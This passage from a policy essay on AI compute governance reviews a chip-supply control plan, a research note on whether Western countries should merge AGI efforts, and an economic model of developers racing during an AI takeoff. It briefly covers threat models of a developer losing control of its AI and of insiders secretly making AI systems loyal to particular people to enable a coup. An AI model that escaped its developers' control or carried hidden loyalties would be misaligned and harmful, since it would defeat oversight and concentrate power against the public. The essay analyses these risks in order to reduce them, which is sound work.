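Belfield's plan has a different weakness because it depends on control of the chip supply. That control is strong for now, but it doesn't cover chips already installed, and smugglers can supply some more. The plan also requires countries to trust the suppliers. A government that passed every inspection would want a guarantee that Washington could not block its chips for some unrelated reason.

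### One Western project or several

The best-developed argument about concentration is more about developers than data centers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought calls it a rough research note.

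Merging projects could both strengthen and weaken security. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, and more money and government help to guard them. But it is also a more attractive target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. Some weak points also increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a single project that grew much larger than the separate ones combined could have more of them in total.

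Forethought concludes that a merger's effect on the chance of theft is unclear. It thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. Separate projects could also become safer if the US government provided or required strong security.

But a thief can choose the weakest project, and strong security at two projects does not protect a third. If each of three projects had a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14%. Merging them would increase the risk of theft only if the merged project's greater appeal to attackers raised its chance from 5% to more than 14%.

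This objection applies fully only when the weakest project's model is more capable than the published ones. Until then, a new national developer with poor security adds little to the risk of theft. After that, it could make the security spending of every developer at its level ineffective, because thieves could steal a comparable model from it instead.

Forethought leans against merging mainly because of the power a single project would hold. The project would face no Western competitor able to match its systems or expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also be closer to the US government. A small group inside the project could more easily keep the most capable systems for itself or secretly make them loyal to particular people, which would raise the risk of a coup. The project could have rules to prevent this, such as letting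 outside companies sell access to its models, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them.

The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. The argument gives some support to independent national developers, because a single Western project would leave every other country dependent on Washington. But a government that owns its country's only large cluster and controls its only advanced developer also concentrates power over its own citizens, even as it spreads power among states. Having several developers share one site, with inspectors from more than one country, would avoid some of that danger without adding buildings.

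### Racing and the number of developers

More developers could also make AI more dangerous without any theft, by pushing one another to move too fast. The economist Li Gan models this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model considers several equally equipped developers during a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. If any one developer has a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI, every developer loses its potential gains.

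If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds. In equilibrium, a developer accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger, measured as cumulative hazard, by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience. *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The formula multiplies *r* by *N* because each developer considers only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. The rest of the formula reflects the chance of taking the prize from a rival. Although *π* shrinks as *N* grows, the whole expression still rises, so each developer demands a bigger safety gain before it will slow down.

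| Developers | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

A fifth developer changes nothing in the last two columns, because the developers are already going as fast as the model allows.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and an 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set *κ* so that three developers would use half their computing power for capability. The share used for safety stays fixed at 5%, and developers can't change course partway through.

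The version in the table also assumes that adding a developer doesn't add danger at a given speed, so the whole increase comes from racing. Gan also tried the more natural assumption that each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Developers may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in all the calibrated cases, which covered one to five developers. This result is numerical, and other inputs could reverse it.

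The model's most important assumption for national clusters is that every newcomer has as much computing power as the leaders. A developer at a gigafactory with a fiftieth of the leaders' capacity would not meet it. The model's formula also gives a developer that arrives a year behind two tied leaders about a 17% chance of winning the prize, which seems too high. The result is therefore a warning about the few countries that could get close to the frontier, and it does not apply to a site that only runs finished models.

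The model also gives some support to publishing. If every developer released its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace they would choose together. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The model also leaves out misuse, which is the main danger of publishing an AI model like Kimi K3.

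In this model, if one of the three developers slowed to the jointly chosen pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 57%, because the other two would keep racing. If a common rule held all three to that pace, the chance would fall to 6% and the takeoff would take 69 months. Removing one developer and letting the other two race would help far less, lowering the chance only to 53%. But any developer could improve its odds of winning by secretly breaking the rule, so governments would need inspectors at every cluster large enough to take part in the race.
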